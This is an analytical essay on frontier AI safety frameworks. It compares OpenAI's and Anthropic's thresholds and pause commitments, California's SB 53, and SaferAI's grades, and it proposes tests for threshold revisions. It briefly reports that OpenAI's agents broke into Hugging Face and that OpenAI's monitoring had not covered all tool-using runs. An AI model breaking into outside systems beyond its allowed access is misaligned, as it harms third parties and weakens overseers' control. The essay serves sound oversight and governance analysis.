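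OpenAI sets a much lower bar for severe harm in the document it wrote to meet its legal duties than in its own *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU Code. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

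If a developer derives its thresholds from the harm it wants to prevent, reducing the minimum damage that counts as harm by a factor of at least 100 should usually lower them. Yet the upper two levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the new document repeat High and Critical almost word for word. One level might suit both definitions, because an AI system that helps a novice make a known weapon could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000. But the document doesn't include that argument, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI recalculated the levels or copied them.

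Companies that have signed the same code can also choose very different levels for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether, for several months, progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company whose research had sped up threefold could be well over Anthropic's threshold but well under OpenAI's, although the two use different baselines. The planned responses also differ. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development when its threshold is reached, at least until the company has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic mostly plans closer scrutiny. A stricter response can justify a higher level, but regulators would find it hard to compare the two companies.

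Legal requirements seem to have more influence over which dangers a developer covers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, arguing that the problem mostly needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for society to act did not excuse OpenAI from acting too. The May 2026 document brings the topic back as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories, but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

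The new document does add some commitments. For each model, OpenAI promises to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Every six months it must consider whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. The second exception could apply often at a company that releases models frequently.

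OpenAI will reassess the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. It can therefore start using a new threshold before explaining the change publicly. The company's board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary see material changes "for oversight", but this wording does not require their approval.

### California's first year

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They say that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose evidence is meant to ease this dilemma, because the state can base later rules on what it learns.

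A year after the law passed, though, they think California still has to settle several basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen the network of model evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. California has required companies to explain themselves but is still building the means to check what they write. Few people can do this checking, and some change employers. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

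How much detail to require may be the most important of these choices, because California fines companies for breaking their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that three out of ten experts rate as equal to a leading specialist, while another promises to take "appropriate action" if a model becomes dangerous. The state could easily show that the first promise had been broken, but would struggle to prove the same of the second. Without a minimum level of detail, companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. A $1 million fine is small compared with what a delayed release could cost a leading developer, so the effect on reputation probably matters more.

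### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion, which it calls the peer ceiling.

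| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices that SaferAI was looking for, and the reviewers accept that a young field may score badly. The field's youth explains less well why companies fall short of the peer ceiling, because at least one competitor has already adopted each practice. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without waiting for new science. For example, seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors, whom large companies already know how to hire.

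All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers not yet identified. A company with these gaps can apply its thresholds faithfully without knowing how much risk it is accepting or where that risk comes from.

SaferAI graded companies' written policies, and companies may behave better or worse than what they wrote. By November 2026, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its April 2025 framework did not include this sequence of reviews, so a grader could not have given credit for it. A grader also could not have learned from the framework about an important weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it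 had focused its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

The scores also record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and involve some subjective judgement. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that feels unfairly treated can point to the exact mistake. But even careful scoring can't show whether a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes burdensome. Two months after the grading, the highest-scoring company withdrew one of its best-known promises.

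### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready in time. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reasons were the ambiguity of its capability levels and its worry that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

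Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change the tests, or to apply safeguards whenever there is doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but they are a weak reason to give up pausing. If anything, a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has a greater need for a rule about what to do when its safeguards are not ready.

The argument about competitors does apply to pausing, so it makes sense for the decision to depend on the size of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were level with two rivals, pausing would barely change when a dangerous ability reached the world, and the company would lose revenue and influence during the pause. If it were a year ahead, pausing could delay the danger by up to a year.

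But the condition is weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. If three developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop. All three would have stopped if they had kept an unconditional pledge. Each company that makes an exception for competition gives the others a reason to make one. Anthropic would also have to judge for itself how far ahead it was, though it sees little of its rivals' unreleased models.

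OpenAI has a related exception for weakening safeguards rather than continuing development. It can lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

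Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of serious attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The public announcement is a more useful protection, because outsiders could object if they thought the overall risk would rise.

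Recent events support the companies' claim that caution is costly. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Recent events also show that a company can slow down for a while without waiting for its rivals to do the same. After that summer's training pauses, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But a delay of weeks or months is weak evidence of whether any company would accept one of a year or more.

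A common threshold would largely remove the problem, since everyone would have to stop at the same point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. The proposal is consistent with the argument about competitors, but it doesn't help with a model that reaches a threshold before governments or companies reach any agreement.

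### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its *Preparedness Framework* to bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security together across training and release. It concluded that upcoming models required an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Free Press Journal reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI said it was not reacting only to the Hugging Face break-in.

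There is a strong case for rewriting OpenAI's framework, because it is least specific about the most dangerous models. The April 2025 text lists controls for High models but none for Critical ones. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

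Astra reached the Critical threshold before a Critical standard had been published, so OpenAI had to set its controls in August 2026 without one. Some training that met those controls continued.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed its rule, since it set stricter controls and allowed only the work that met them. But it chose those controls when it already had the model and every week of delay was expensive. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have debated whether it was strict enough before any decision depended on it, and later compared it with what OpenAI did in August.

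When the April 2025 version appeared, ailabwatch pointed out this weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the 2023 one but underspecified. It argued that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework was not much of a commitment.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework, but its practice has changed. In November it described a process built on reviews at each stage of development and on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. It said it "may" review its decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release that the framework covers. The difference could reflect the larger number of decisions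 in the new process, many of which come long before release. Until OpenAI publishes the rewritten framework, outsiders can't tell which decisions must still go to the group or whether the Critical level will change.

### Telling learning from loosening

Critics suspect that companies change their thresholds when their models come close to reaching them. SaferAI's reviewers found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic reworded its upper biological threshold in May 2026. A month later, it judged that Mythos 5 fell below that threshold, with less confidence than for earlier models.

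The timing of a change to a threshold is weak evidence of a company's motives. A company learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because staff discover only then that the wording is ambiguous or that a test measures the wrong thing. An honest company and an evasive one would both make many of their changes at that point. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know how the company made each change and what effect the change had.

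One useful test of a threshold change is whether the company gave notice. If it publishes a proposed threshold 60 days before using it, specialists can object while the company can still change its mind. The threshold in force when a model's training began should continue to apply to that model unless the new one is stricter. Otherwise the company can look at the model's results and then choose a threshold just above them. The notice period should apply only to changes that loosen a threshold, so that a company that discovers a new danger can tighten one at once.

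The company should also state the evidence that led to the change, in enough detail for others to dispute it. Anthropic said its new biological wording would fit the danger better, which is an aim rather than evidence. A study in which expert teams had a model's help but still failed for lack of one specialist would support the new focus on replacing a rare specialist, while a study in which such teams succeeded would undermine it.

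Outside review matters most when the evidence is secret. A reviewer should see the old and new wording, the results for recent models and the company's forecasts, and should be free to publish a conclusion even if the company redacts the data behind it. METR did roughly this when it reviewed Anthropic's research threshold. If a change loosens a threshold, the review should come before it takes effect, and someone other than the executives proposing the change should choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make that choice.

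The most revealing test is to report the old threshold's verdict beside the new one. The company applies both to the new model and to several earlier ones, and publishes a table like this hypothetical one:

| Model | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Released last year | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Released in spring | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Awaiting release | Crossed | Not crossed |

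Here the revision clears one model and no longer clears another, so it isn't simply more permissive. But the newly cleared model is the only one the company still wants to release, and readers would want to know why the revision clears it. If all three rows had stayed the same, the change would have been mostly in wording. The extra work is small because the company already has the test results.

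The same method works for commitments such as the pledge to pause. In each risk report, Anthropic could state whether its 2023 policy would have required a pause. If it never would have, dropping the pledge would have made little practical difference so far. The first time a pause would have been required, the public would learn how much the change had reduced safety, and Anthropic would have to defend its decision to continue.

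OpenAI came fairly close to passing this test with Astra. It announced the rewrite before replacing the framework, applied the existing Critical threshold to the model, and reported that the model had crossed it. It also promised to involve outside organisations. If it now publishes a new cyber threshold, it should apply that to Astra too. If Astra does not reach the new threshold, OpenAI would need a very good explanation for setting it at that level.

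A company's record over several years provides another check. If it revises its thresholds only because it has learned something, some changes should make them stricter and others more lenient. If each honest revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance that eight in a row would all be more lenient would be 1 in 256. Real revisions don't follow these odds, since a company that began with very cautious thresholds might have good reason to relax most of them. But after a run like that, the company should have to show that its early thresholds were too strict.
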